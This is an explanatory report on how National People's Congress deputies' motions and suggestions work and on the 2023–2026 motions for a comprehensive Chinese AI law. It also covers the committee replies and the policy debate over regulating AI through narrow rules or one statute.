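# Motions by National People's Congress deputies for an AI law and deepfake rules in China, 2024–2025

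## What can an NPC deputy propose, and what happens to the proposal?

At the 2024 and 2025 sessions of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, some members, known as deputies, asked for a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. Others asked for rules on AI face-swapping and voice cloning. Some of the requests for an AI law were formal motions, which a committee of the legislature has to review. The best-known request on face-swapping, from Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, was a suggestion, which is less formal and usually goes to a government agency. Press reports often confuse motions with suggestions.

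The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full once a year, in March, for around ten days. For the rest of the year its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, acts as the working legislature and passes most national laws. The NPC also has ten special committees, made up of deputies, which draft laws and review motions in their own fields. The motions for an AI law go to the Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee ("the Committee").

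The *FAQs* (2025) on NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, describe the full NPC as a rubber stamp because it has never voted down an item on its agenda. The Standing Committee is less of one because it has failed to pass one bill and indefinitely shelved four others. The hard part for a deputy is therefore getting a proposal onto an agenda or into a plan.

### Motions and suggestions

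A motion (yi'an, 议案) asks the NPC itself to act, nearly always by making or changing a law. Some English-language sources call it a "bill" or "delegate bill". It needs the backing of at least 30 deputies or of one of the NPC's 35 delegations. Under the Rules of Procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), a delegation can submit a motion only if a majority of all its members vote for it. Article 15 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025) requires a motion to state its purpose, its grounds and a plan for what the legislature should do.

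A suggestion (jianyi, 建议) needs one signature. It can deal with any aspect of official work and most often goes to an agency of the State Council, China's cabinet. Like a motion, it can ask for a new law, such as an AI law, which is probably why reporters confuse the two. But only a motion obliges a special committee to report on the idea.

The body that receives a deputy's suggestion must reply to the deputy, normally within three months of the referral, or within six if the matter is difficult. Under the Rules of Procedure, a dissatisfied deputy can object, and the Standing Committee's office then sends the matter back to the same body, or to a higher one, for a new reply. The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, can also select key suggestions for closer supervision.

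| | Motion | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Who must sign | A delegation, or at least 30 deputies | One deputy |
| Who receives it | The NPC, which passes it to a special committee | Usually a State Council agency |
| What answer is due | A committee report to the Standing Committee | A reply to the deputy in three months, or six at most |
| What becomes public | Title, lead sponsor, number of sponsors, and a summary in the committee's report | Some of the replies, and a report on how agencies handled the suggestions |
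| Number in 2025 | 269 | 9,160 |

The NPC does not publish the text of motions. According to *A First Look at NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2024), an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, information about them comes out in three stages. Totals and themes appear in March. The Standing Committee's gazette then lists titles and lead sponsors, usually a few months late, and the special committees report at the end of the year. Until then, the public knows a motion's contents mainly from what its sponsors have told the media.

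### From the March session to the year-end report

Sponsors hand in their motions in the first days of the session. The session's secretariat, a temporary body with professional staff, screens the motions and makes a recommendation to the Presidium. The Presidium presides over the session and has the legal power to put a motion on the agenda.

A deputy's motion almost never reaches the agenda of the session at which it is introduced. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) found only one motion in 45 years that the secretariat had recommended to a sitting session, a 1993 request from the Guangdong delegation that the NPC authorise a body to prepare for the handover of Hong Kong. In recent years the secretariat has reported, in nearly the same words each time, that no motion needs to be added to the agenda.

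One reason motions don't reach the floor is that the organisers fix the agenda and timetable almost completely in advance. Li Bojun, a former Standing Committee official quoted by NPC Observer, wrote that new motions could introduce "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". The other reason is that many motions contain nothing the NPC could vote on. A state institution that submits a bill must attach a draft law and an explanation, while a deputies' motion should only "ideally" include them. About half of motions do (51.8% in 2021, the last year with a figure). The rest describe a problem and list what a law should cover. Deputies keep their ordinary jobs, and drafting a statute can take years. Still, the fixed agenda looks like the more important reason, because motions with a draft don't reach the floor either.

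After the session, each motion goes to a special committee. Over the next four to six months, the committee asks the relevant ministries, Communist Party bodies and other organisations for their opinions and contacts the sponsors. The Deputies Law, as amended in March 2025, requires committees to stay in touch with sponsors, seek their views and keep them informed, whereas the 2021 Rules of Procedure only allowed committees to invite sponsors to their meetings.

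Some committees were already consulting state bodies and sponsors when they reviewed motions. According to *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2023), the NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee consulted the supreme court, the top prosecutor's office and the ministries of justice and public security, among others, on 37 motions. It reached sponsors by telephone, on WeChat, and through visits and meetings. The committee went through the motions one by one at a meeting in September, and the Standing Committee approved its report in October.

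Special committees report in October or December, and the Committee's month varies from year to year. Each report groups motions by the law they concern, summarises the sponsors' case in a few lines, gives the ministries' views and ends with a recommendation. These reports are often the best public evidence of a ministry's views on a law that nobody has yet submitted.

### The five usual outcomes

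Committees have no fixed list of answers to choose from. NPC Observer sorts what they write into five groups, starting with the motions whose proposals are closest to becoming law:

1. The legislature passed the law in question later that year. The committee reports that it studied the motion and that the law incorporates some of its proposals.
2. A draft is already before the legislature. The Constitution and Law Committee, which takes all such motions, promises to study the proposals and "actively" incorporate them.
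3. The project is in a legislative plan, but the drafters have not finished. The committee asks them to consider the motion and to hurry up, and it generally discloses how far they have got.
4. The project is in no plan, and the committee thinks it should be. It recommends adding the law in due course, or asks the responsible department to come up with legislative proposals.
5. The committee considers a law premature or inadvisable. It points to existing policies, recommends lower-level regulations first, or calls for better enforcement of the laws China already has.

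The last two are hard to tell apart because committees and ministries rarely say no outright. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026) gives several examples. Regulators agreed "in principle" with a motion for a law on the low-altitude economy (drones and other craft flying below 1,000 metres), but explained that the industry was still in transition and that no country had mature experience to draw on. The committee told them to strengthen their research and make proposals "at the appropriate time". The National Data Administration and other departments turned down a law on cross-border data flows by promising to carry out existing policy.

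Another stock phrase, "when conditions are ripe", is somewhat more encouraging. A committee that uses it accepts the case for legislation, at least in general terms, but sets no date and commits nobody to a draft. The Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which compiles the plans, ranks projects by urgency and ripeness. Judging by the 2025 reports, a project is ripe when regulators have enough experience of the subject and the main ministries agree. Two ministries and a Party office thought conditions had matured for a proposed agricultural insurance law, but the financial regulator did not. The responsible committee sided with the majority and promised to push for a place in the 2026 plan.

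The wait can also be long. Deputies have asked every year since 2018 for longer compulsory education, and in 2025 the Committee again recommended amending the law "when conditions are ripe". A geological survey law that got the same answer that year already had a draft, written by the China Geological Survey. The Committee also used the phrase in 2023 about a motion for an AI law. It is a poor guide to how close a law is, and the ministries' comments alongside it are more informative.

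### Grades of project in a legislative plan

The Standing Committee has adopted a five-year legislative plan each term since 1993 and an annual one since 2008. Its current five-year plan dates from 2023 and sorts projects by how ready they are. The State Council has its own annual plans.

Category I is for drafts that are mature enough to submit within the five-year term. It has 79 projects, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Category II is for drafts that need more work first. Category III consists of research projects in about a dozen broad areas where, as NPC Observer explains, further study is needed to determine which laws are necessary and feasible. In the annual plans, a "backup project" is a law that the responsible bodies should keep researching and drafting. The Standing Committee has not scheduled it but may take it up that year if the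 draft is ready.

None of these grades guarantees that a law will pass, and a law missing from the five-year plan can pass before one that is in it. NPC Observer (2023) places the five-year plans between binding instructions and recommendations, though closer to the former. It quotes Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, calling the plan "aspirational and guiding in nature". Zhao said that the most urgent projects in Categories I and II should come first, and that Category III projects, and even unlisted ones, could enter an annual plan if practice requires it and conditions are ripe.

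### Why the number of motions has fallen

Deputies submitted 61 motions in 1983 and more than 1,300 in 2004, according to Zou's *How do NPC deputies perform their duties?*, an article by the state broadcaster CGTN. The yearly average was 473 from 2013 to 2017 and 456 from 2018 to 2022. The number fell to 271 in 2023, and was 298 in 2024 and 269 in 2025. Deputies submitted 226 motions in March 2026, according to Cao's *Motions prioritize emerging industries* (2026).

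Of the 269 motions in 2025, 268 were for legislation, split almost evenly between new laws and changes to existing ones. The other was a request to inspect how well officials enforce the National Flag Law. More than 60% of the motions concerned projects already in the Standing Committee's plans.

Suggestions are far more numerous. Deputies made 9,160 in 2025, and officials assigned them to 211 organisations on 26 March, according to *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* by Kong (2026), an official of the Standing Committee's Deputies Affairs Commission. All had received answers by November, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025), but an answer does not mean that a suggestion was adopted.

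Motions have become much rarer. A new NPC usually produces few in its first year, because many deputies are newcomers who must find 29 co-signers. That would explain the low number in 2023 but not in the years since. Changhao (2025), in *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills*, infers that the Standing Committee has been deliberately limiting the number by vetting motions before deputies submit them.

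Evidence of how proposals are vetted comes from the NPC Standing Committee's annual plans for its work with deputies. The 2025 plan, *全国人大常委会２０２５年度代表工作计划* (2025), provides for briefing deputies on current policies, departments' priorities and what happened to earlier proposals. It also calls for joint checks of each proposal on political, legal and quality grounds, and for more attention to quality rather than pursuing quantity. Delegations also seem to have played a larger part in the vetting since 2023. Changhao infers from this that at least some motions are dropped early because they are politically unwelcome, duplicate others or don't fit an agency's priorities.

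The plan shows that the vetting exists and what it is for. Changhao only tentatively infers that it caused the fall in motions. The same checks apply to suggestions, yet their number had been trending upward for several terms. Changhao guesses that a suggestion, which needs only one signature, is harder to monitor than a motion, which needs thirty. The 2026 figures fit the inference a little better, because suggestions also fell, to 8,406 (Cao 2026, *8,406 suggestions from national lawmakers forwarded for review*). That was a drop of about 8%, compared with 16% for motions, though one year is limited evidence.

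If Changhao is right, submitted motions have already been screened for fit with official priorities, so a motion for a new law would be poor evidence that its sponsors disagree with the government.

### How motions influence lawmaking

Neither the NPC nor its Standing Committee has acted directly on a deputies' legislative motion in the last four decades. In 2017, Xing Binwen, now a law professor at Jilin University, published the most thorough study of what motions achieve instead. Xing reviewed the special committees' reports on 10,072 motions from 1983 to 2015 and, according to NPC Observer's summary, found four kinds of indirect influence.

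Motions can put a subject into a legislative plan. Xing's examples include the 1993 consumer protection law. NPC Observer reports that a 2021 motion for a law to protect black soil, a type of fertile farmland, led the Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee to draft the Black Soil Protection Law and submit it the same year. Since 2015, the Legislation Law has required the Standing Committee to consider motions and suggestions when it draws up its plans, so it finalises each annual plan only after the March session.

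It is hard to say how often a motion makes this kind of difference. Cao's *Deputies now more engaged in legislation* (2025) cites a Standing Committee spokesman who counted 19 legislative items, related to 43 motions, that had passed, were under review or were in the planning schedule. But most motions ask for laws that are already planned, so the count doesn't show how many of the motions prompted legislation.

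Repeated motions can also speed up a project already planned. They build agreement on difficult laws and require the drafters to explain their progress publicly every year.

Third, a motion can influence the content of a government draft. This influence is the hardest to measure because outsiders can't compare the draft with the unpublished motion. The clearest case, which has had no parallel since, is a 2007 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law that the Standing Committee based mainly on a motion from earlier that year. The motion's lead sponsor was the president of Hunan's high court, who was presumably better placed than most deputies to write a usable text.

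Finally, motions can push agencies to enforce existing law better, or to admit that it has gaps. For years, deputies asked for a Household Registration Law to replace regulations from the 1950s. In 2002 the responsible committee conceded that the regulations "no longer met practical needs" and conflicted with later laws. The proposed law first appeared as a formal project in a five-year plan in 2023.

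## What did the motions for an AI law ask for, and how did the Committee answer?

Deputies asked for a comprehensive AI law in formal motions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 motion was a short list of principles, and the 2024 motion stressed state secrets and espionage. By June 2025 the press was reporting a fuller outline with four tiers of risk. The Committee backed the idea of a law in its 2023 and 2024 reports but has never set a date. In 2024 it reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology had a "framework draft", the most concrete progress it has disclosed.

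### 2023: rights, ethics and a regulator

Fang Lan, a deputy from Shaanxi province, led the 2023 motion with 30 sponsors, the legal minimum. The National People's Congress' *2023 Special Committee Year-end Reports* (2023) contains the Committee's summary and answer. The sponsors argued that AI was spreading into every part of life and that serious problems with safety, ethics and privacy remained although the state kept tightening its rules. They wanted a law to protect basic human rights and values, regulate ethical conduct, set up a suitable system of supervision and review, and strengthen international cooperation and standards.

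The Committee agreed on its answer at a meeting on 17 November 2023. It first cited existing local AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen passed in 2022, and interim measures on generative AI services that seven national agencies issued in July 2023. It then said that the State Council had included an AI law in its own plan for that year. State Council departments had started preliminary research and held discussions on privacy and on who is liable when AI causes harm.

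The Committee promised to study the main issues itself and to press those departments to take up the sponsors' proposals and move faster. It also said it would try to get the law into the Standing Committee's annual plan "when conditions are ripe". It didn't name the departments or report any disagreement among them, and it didn't respond separately to the demands on human rights, ethics and international cooperation.

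The Committee's answers to other motions suggest that it accepted the case for a separate AI law. It had 44 motions that year, only two of them on science and technology. Nineteen concerned laws that were already in the Standing Committee's plans. The AI motion was in the next group, 17 motions on ten projects for which the Committee wanted more research and drafting. Below that were seven motions, including one for a ban on smoking in public places, whose ideas the Committee thought could go into other laws or into better administration. It could have put the AI motion there too, by recommending that existing laws absorb the sponsors' proposals.

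That still didn't put the law close to passing, because the middle group included proposals at very different stages. The National Health Commission had already drafted amendments to the laws on blood donation and occupational disease. Government departments had answered a request for longer compulsory education by stressing how much work remained on the existing nine years. The Committee made much the same recommendation for all of these as for the AI law, which was still being researched and had no draft that the Committee mentioned.

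The Committee mentioned only an annual plan for the AI law, while it hoped each of the other nine projects would get a place in either the five-year plan or an annual plan. It didn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the new five-year plan already listed AI legislation as a research topic.

The *January 2024* issue of NPC Observer's newsletter sorted the year's motions into "hopefuls" and "long shots" and put the AI law among the hopefuls (Changhao, 2024).

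### 2024: state secrets and a framework draft

Fang Yan and other deputies submitted the 2024 motion. According to *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025), they wanted a law to regulate the development and use of AI, and in particular to strengthen the protection of state secrets and prevent AI-driven espionage. The Committee's summary of the 2023 motion had not mentioned state secrets or espionage.

The change probably reflects a different sponsor more than a shift in deputies' opinions. The deputy Fang Yan led at least five motions in 2023, on subjects from foreign relations to financial stability. Fang Lan's other motions that year dealt with farmland, water and the ecology of the Qinghai–Tibet plateau. Both seem to have sponsored motions regularly and taken up AI as one topic among many.

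Some Chinese legal scholars worried instead that a law would put too much weight on security. In *人工智能立法*, a journal article on what China could learn from the European Union, Xu and Zhang (2024) argued that an AI law should balance development against security and set a clear minimum standard of safety. They warned against "pan-securitisation", meaning treating so many things as security matters that innovation suffers.

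In 2023 the Committee had told Fang Lan only that unnamed departments were doing research. Its answer to Fang Yan disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had drawn up a "framework draft". The Committee was also doing its own research, and it promised to follow the development of AI and urge those responsible to speed up.

A "framework draft" is presumably an outline of chapters and main principles, and less than a full set of articles. Other projects in the special committees' 2024 reports, as Changhao summarises them, give some idea of where that put the AI law:

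- The Ministry of Ecology and Environment had completed a draft climate change law, although climate legislation, like AI legislation, was only a research project in the five-year plan.
- The Financial and Economic Affairs Committee had formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies for a law to promote the digital economy, and work had begun in May 2024.
- The Ministry of Civil Affairs had a preliminary draft of a child welfare law.
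- Deputies had also asked for a law on computer chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, replied that whether such a law was necessary or feasible needed more study, and the responsible committee agreed.

The AI law was well ahead of the chips law, since a ministry was at least writing something, but it was behind the climate law. Changhao reports no views from other ministries, so it's hard to tell from the answer whether they agreed on what the law should contain.

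The Committee's hope from 2023 had also partly come true by then, because the Standing Committee's annual plan for 2024 included AI legislation, though only as a backup project. Fang Lan's motion may have helped a little, but the State Council was already planning an AI law when the Committee answered the motion, so the listing is weak evidence of the motion's influence.

### 2025: five areas and four tiers of risk

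Deputies called for an AI law again in March 2025. The best-known account of what they wanted is a front-page report that *Legal Daily*, a leading Chinese legal newspaper, ran on 17 June. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* translates its headline as "Multiple NPC Representatives Propose Drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law".

The number of motions is unclear from the headline, because "multiple" deputies could have backed a single motion or several, and some could have made suggestions instead. Neither Geopolitechs nor Changhao gives a number or names the lead sponsors.

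*Legal Daily* reported demands in five areas: support for innovation, risk tiers, ethical assessment, international competition and cooperation, and legal liability. Support for innovation would include state funding and favourable financial policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), an entry in an online tracker of technology policy. Fang Lan's motion had already included ethics and international cooperation. State secrets and espionage, Fang Yan's main concerns, are not among the five areas.

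The risk tiers are the most specific of these demands, and they closely match those in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission also describes the Act as having four levels, and calls the third "transparency risk". The deputies, or the experts who advised them, very likely borrowed the scheme.

| Tier in the deputies' proposal | Closest level in the EU AI Act | What the EU law does at that level |
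|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risk | Bans listed practices, such as social scoring and some harmful manipulation |
| High-risk | High risk | Allows uses such as screening job applicants, but requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Transparency risk | Makes companies tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and requires labels on deepfakes |
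| Low-risk | Minimal or no risk | Adds almost no new duties |

The EU law mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot, software for ranking job applicants, and a spam filter. It would have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system. The ranking software would have to meet the much heavier high-risk requirements, and the spam filter would face almost no new rules.

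A Chinese law could use the same tier names as the EU's and still put different uses in each tier. The hardest choices are which practices to ban, which uses to count as high-risk, and what exceptions to give the police and other state bodies. Four tiers also leave open how to regulate general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of different uses. The EU has separate rules for these models, with extra duties for those it considers a systemic risk.

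Xu and Zhang also drew on the EU law but were wary of fixed categories. They listed rigid regulation among the weaknesses of China's current approach to AI legislation, and proposed adjusting the rules to the setting in which people use a system, so that regulators control neither too much nor too little. This approach is compatible with tiers, as long as regulators can move a use from one tier to another without an amendment to the law.

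Chinese scholars had already produced a full draft law with a different emphasis in March 2024. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* came from a group that included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. It has no official status and is separate from the science ministry's framework draft. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the draft's compliance and supervision rules place special emphasis on "critical AI".

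A regulator using a category for critical systems mainly has to decide whether a system is important enough to need stricter supervision. Under the deputies' tiers, the regulator must also decide whether to ban a use outright or whether telling users about it is enough. The two approaches could overlap a good deal in practice, since many critical systems would probably also be high-risk.

The scholars were also more specific than the press accounts of the deputies' demands. They specified when developers, providers or users would be liable for the misuse of AI. They would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which would help the industry considerably, and would protect content that people make with AI tools as intellectual property. The deputies also wanted rules on liability, which could mean penalties or compensation for victims. In Chinese statutes, a chapter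 on "legal liability" usually sets out penalties for breaking the law, and compensation is a separate matter. The State Council's early research had included compensation.

### A report of demands, and another answer without news

Some English-language coverage presented the *Legal Daily* report as an official announcement. Digital Policy Alert recorded that the Standing Committee had "announced a motion" on 17 June and marked the law as "under deliberation". *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (Werner, 2025), an article on the website of the company BABL AI, attributed the proposal to the whole legislature in its title, but a later update to the article correctly attributed it to members of the NPC.

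*Legal Daily* reported deputies' demands. By June, any motions for an AI law from the March session were already with the Committee. At that stage, calling a motion "under deliberation" can only mean that a committee is considering what to recommend. It doesn't mean that the Standing Committee has a bill before it or that anyone has decided to legislate.

In its annual work report on 8 March 2025, the Standing Committee had said that it planned to consider 34 bills that year and promised to intensify its research on AI legislation, according to *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025).

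The Committee apparently had no further step to report when it answered the 2025 motions, a year after it disclosed the framework draft. Changhao, who reviewed the special committees' reports for that year, found "no meaningful updates" on the AI law and so left it out of the newsletter's summary. The Committee may well have repeated that drafting was under way, but Changhao calls the law "closely watched" and would surely have counted a finished draft, or a date for submitting one, as meaningful.

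## Why has China not passed a comprehensive AI law?

The main reason seems to be that the officials in charge of China's lawmaking chose to regulate AI through narrower rules first. As late as March 2026 they hadn't settled what form a general law should take, but they never rejected the idea. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then stopped listing it by name. In the second half of 2026 the state planning agency twice promised to speed up the work. The government has not published a draft.

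### From "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council first included the law in its legislative plan in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The plan listed a "draft AI law" that the State Council was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee, according to the law professor Zheng Zhifeng in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a set of short essays by eight scholars. The State Council repeated the entry in 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024).

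The State Council seems to have dropped the draft AI law from its annual legislative plan in 2025, and it was still missing in May 2026. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates that year's plan, which lists 14 bills for submission and 28 more in preparation, none of them on AI. The plan mentions AI legislation only in its preface.

| Date | Document | How it describes the project |
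|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council plan | "Draft AI law", in preparation for submission |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | AI legislation, as a research project |
| May 2024 | State Council plan | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law", again in preparation |
| 2024 | Standing Committee annual plan | AI legislation, as a backup project |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | More research on AI legislation |
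| March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "Strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence" |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | "Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
| May 2026 | Standing Committee annual plan | "Healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展), as a backup project |

The new wording commits the State Council to less. A draft on its list is being prepared for the Standing Committee, while the preface lists no bill, drafting agency or date. "Healthy development" could also cover several laws, or one that mostly promotes the industry. But the word "comprehensive" keeps a single statute possible, and the State Council promised to "accelerate" the work, so the change looks more like an admission that no draft was nearly ready than a decision to abandon the law.

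AI is also low on the NPC Standing Committee's legislative agenda. Its *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 34 bills for review, names 22 laws as backup projects, and only then lists AI, in the same line as taxation, support for agriculture and cyberbullying.

Backup projects can advance quickly. One of them, an amendment to the Lawyers Law, was before the Standing Committee by August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Cyberbullying was listed on the same line as AI, and less than three months later, on 29 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a draft law on it, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). But cyberbullying is a much narrower problem than AI, and one regulator could publish a draft on it alone.

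### Weak rules and overlapping regulators

A law passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee outranks a State Council regulation, which outranks a ministry's rules. China's national rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are all ministry-level. Ministries can set only fairly light penalties on their own authority, such as warnings and limited fines, and their rules can't override a statute such as the Copyright Law.

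Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, argued in 2024 that the low rank of the existing rules limits what they can cover and the tools regulators can use. Zhou was presenting the academy's own proposal for an AI law. During the March 2026 session, Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times, that the rules are fragmented, with each one responding to a particular problem. Li said China lacks a higher law that sets general principles and divides responsibility for AI.

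Zhou used a Chinese idiom, "nine dragons governing the water", for the problem of having too many regulators, and wanted the law to give one authority the lead. Companies had told Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that they found it hard to tell how the official evaluation of a large model relates to the separate ethics review, which partly duplicates it.

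In Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026), Nick Chan, a deputy and lawyer from Hong Kong, argues that legislation could draw together the AI cases that courts have already decided and make future rulings consistent. Chan also thinks some of those cases show that the state shouldn't restrict AI too much.

The usual reply is that many Chinese laws already apply to AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, also of CASS, made this argument in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), citing the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. But Zhi concedes that some AI rules rank too low, and wants the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment moved to a higher legal level as a priority for the next three to five years, to give them more authority. On this, Zhi and the supporters of an early law disagree mainly about timing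 and about whether to pass one statute or several.

### The official case for waiting

The fullest public statement of the legislature's thinking is a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Geopolitechs, Wang accepted that AI carries risks but warned against exaggerating them, since too much safety could make China lose its place in the competition between major powers. Wang called "not developing" the greatest insecurity, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle, as an example of how law can hold back an industry.

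Wang proposed going in stages:

- Where possible, stretch existing law through legal or judicial interpretation, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.
- For particular uses, such as self-driving cars, let local governments or the State Council make the rules.
- For urgent problems that existing law can't handle, pass "small, fast, and nimble" laws or amend old ones.

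A general AI law would then deal only with basic issues common to all uses. Wang didn't say that China should never have one.

The government has largely followed this order. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee received in August 2026, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Cities and provinces have passed their own AI regulations, which *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine 瞭望, describes as pathfinding for later rules on AI safety. He Jie, a member of the advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, told 环球时报 that a workable route to an AI law was to let local governments legislate first and then sum up their experience nationally.

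### Is the technology changing too fast?

Zhi thinks lawmakers should wait to pass a national law until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the current rules work in practice. AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them now would, in Zhi's view, end up as empty principles. Separate rules for each field can be more exact, and court cases and local experiments will supply the evidence for a unified law later.

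Many scholars argue that an AI law can be deliberately incomplete. Zheng points out that even the Civil Code, which covers a far more settled field, leaves much open. An AI law could set out what regulators already agree on and include clauses that leave other questions, such as who owns data, to future legislation. Zhang Linghan, who helped write the scholars' draft law, likewise wanted a statute of general provisions that lawmakers would improve step by step, in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024).

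Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University disputed that AI was too unsettled for a comprehensive law. In May 2024, they argued that its risks were becoming stable and easy to classify, even with new systems such as Sora and Claude. AI has changed so much since then that it's hard to rely on their assessment.

Zhi's objection is strong against detailed technical duties, which could be out of date within a year or two, but weaker against the parts of a law that Zhou Hui and Li most want. Lawmakers can decide which agency is in charge and how heavily it may fine a company without predicting what the next model will do. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, takes a similar position in the same Legal Daily interview as Zhi. Dai would focus the law on a framework that sets out which values everyone in the industry must take into account, who makes which decisions, and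 what procedures they must follow.

### Would a law hurt the industry?

Supporters of a law worry about this too. Cheng described China as a leading country that is still catching up, and warned that uniform regulation would slow it down further. Small companies know little about the existing rules, so a law that treated all companies alike could give large ones an advantage.

Cheng concluded that the law should be light and help developers. It would regulate high-risk systems and foundation models more closely than the rest, simplify filing for small companies, and exempt makers of open-source models from liability. Cheng also wanted it to settle the copyright question, having found that Chinese developers mostly trained on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright kept high-quality Chinese material out of reach. An AI law could make training on copyrighted material "fair use",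 which a ministry's rules can't do. Wang Hongyu wanted to solve the same problem through legal interpretation, which would be quicker but would probably give companies less certainty.

Zhou Hui's proposal shows how a law might keep costs down. A company would need a licence only for activities on a "negative list". Services off the list would have to register once they had enough users, while smaller ones and pure research and development would need neither a licence nor registration. Zhou preferred this to a general scheme of risk tiers because unclear boundaries between tiers would make it hard for companies to plan.

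So the cost to industry is mainly an argument about what the law should contain. It supports delay only if officials doubt that they can get a light law through drafting. They might doubt this because several ministries will want powers in the law, but none of those ministries has publicly opposed it. Even the level and form of the legislation were unsettled after three years of planning. Xu Anbiao, a member of both the Standing Committee and its Constitution and Law Committee, told 环球时报 in March 2026 that they still "need study".

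### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee did add AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, through an amendment adopted on 28 October that took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI content was added after the first reading in September, in response to comments. Wang Xiang, the spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, described it as a single article of principle, according to the state broadcaster's report *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (央视新闻, 2025).

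This provision is Article 20 of the adopted law. It commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and safety regulation, and promoting AI's use and "healthy development". A second paragraph supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

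Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law sets out what the state will do about AI. It gives AI companies no specific duties, sets up no regulator and has no risk tiers. Some consultancy summaries credit the amendment with far more, perhaps because it also raised penalties. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported larger fines and, for serious offences, suspension, closure or loss of a licence, but those penalties are for breaching duties elsewhere in the law.

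Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That seems overstated, although ministries can now cite a statute that mentions AI when they write their own rules. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) summarized the amendment for the full NPC in terms of accountability, data security and personal information, and left out AI.

### What happened in 2026

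In the same report, on 9 March, Zhao promised only more research on AI legislation, much as in 2025. But Guo Zhenhua, who headed the group managing motions at the session, listed an AI law first among the new laws deputies wanted in emerging fields, according to Cao. The Standing Committee published the motions' titles and lead sponsors in April, according to Changhao (2026), but their contents won't be available until the year-end reports.

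The government's language became firmer over the following months. In May, Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng still spoke of speeding up "research" on comprehensive legislation (央视新闻, 2026). On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, returned to the earlier name, "AI law", and promised faster progress on it, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

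Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's high-technology department, repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation while improving the laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Officials in 2024 had presented narrow rules as the first stage, but the NDRC now wants to work on narrow rules and comprehensive legislation at the same time.

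It's unclear who is leading the drafting. The science ministry was in charge in 2024, when it had a framework draft, but the NDRC and the justice ministry made most of the public statements in 2026. Neither gave a date. Outside the government, Zhejiang University produced another proposed text in October.

On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. It did so before it had a domestic AI law to consider. The corruption law it passed at the same meeting shows how long a law can take. That law was in Category I of the 2023 five-year legislative plan, the group closest to ready, but still took almost three years to reach a first reading in August 2026. The Standing Committee passed it just over ten weeks later.

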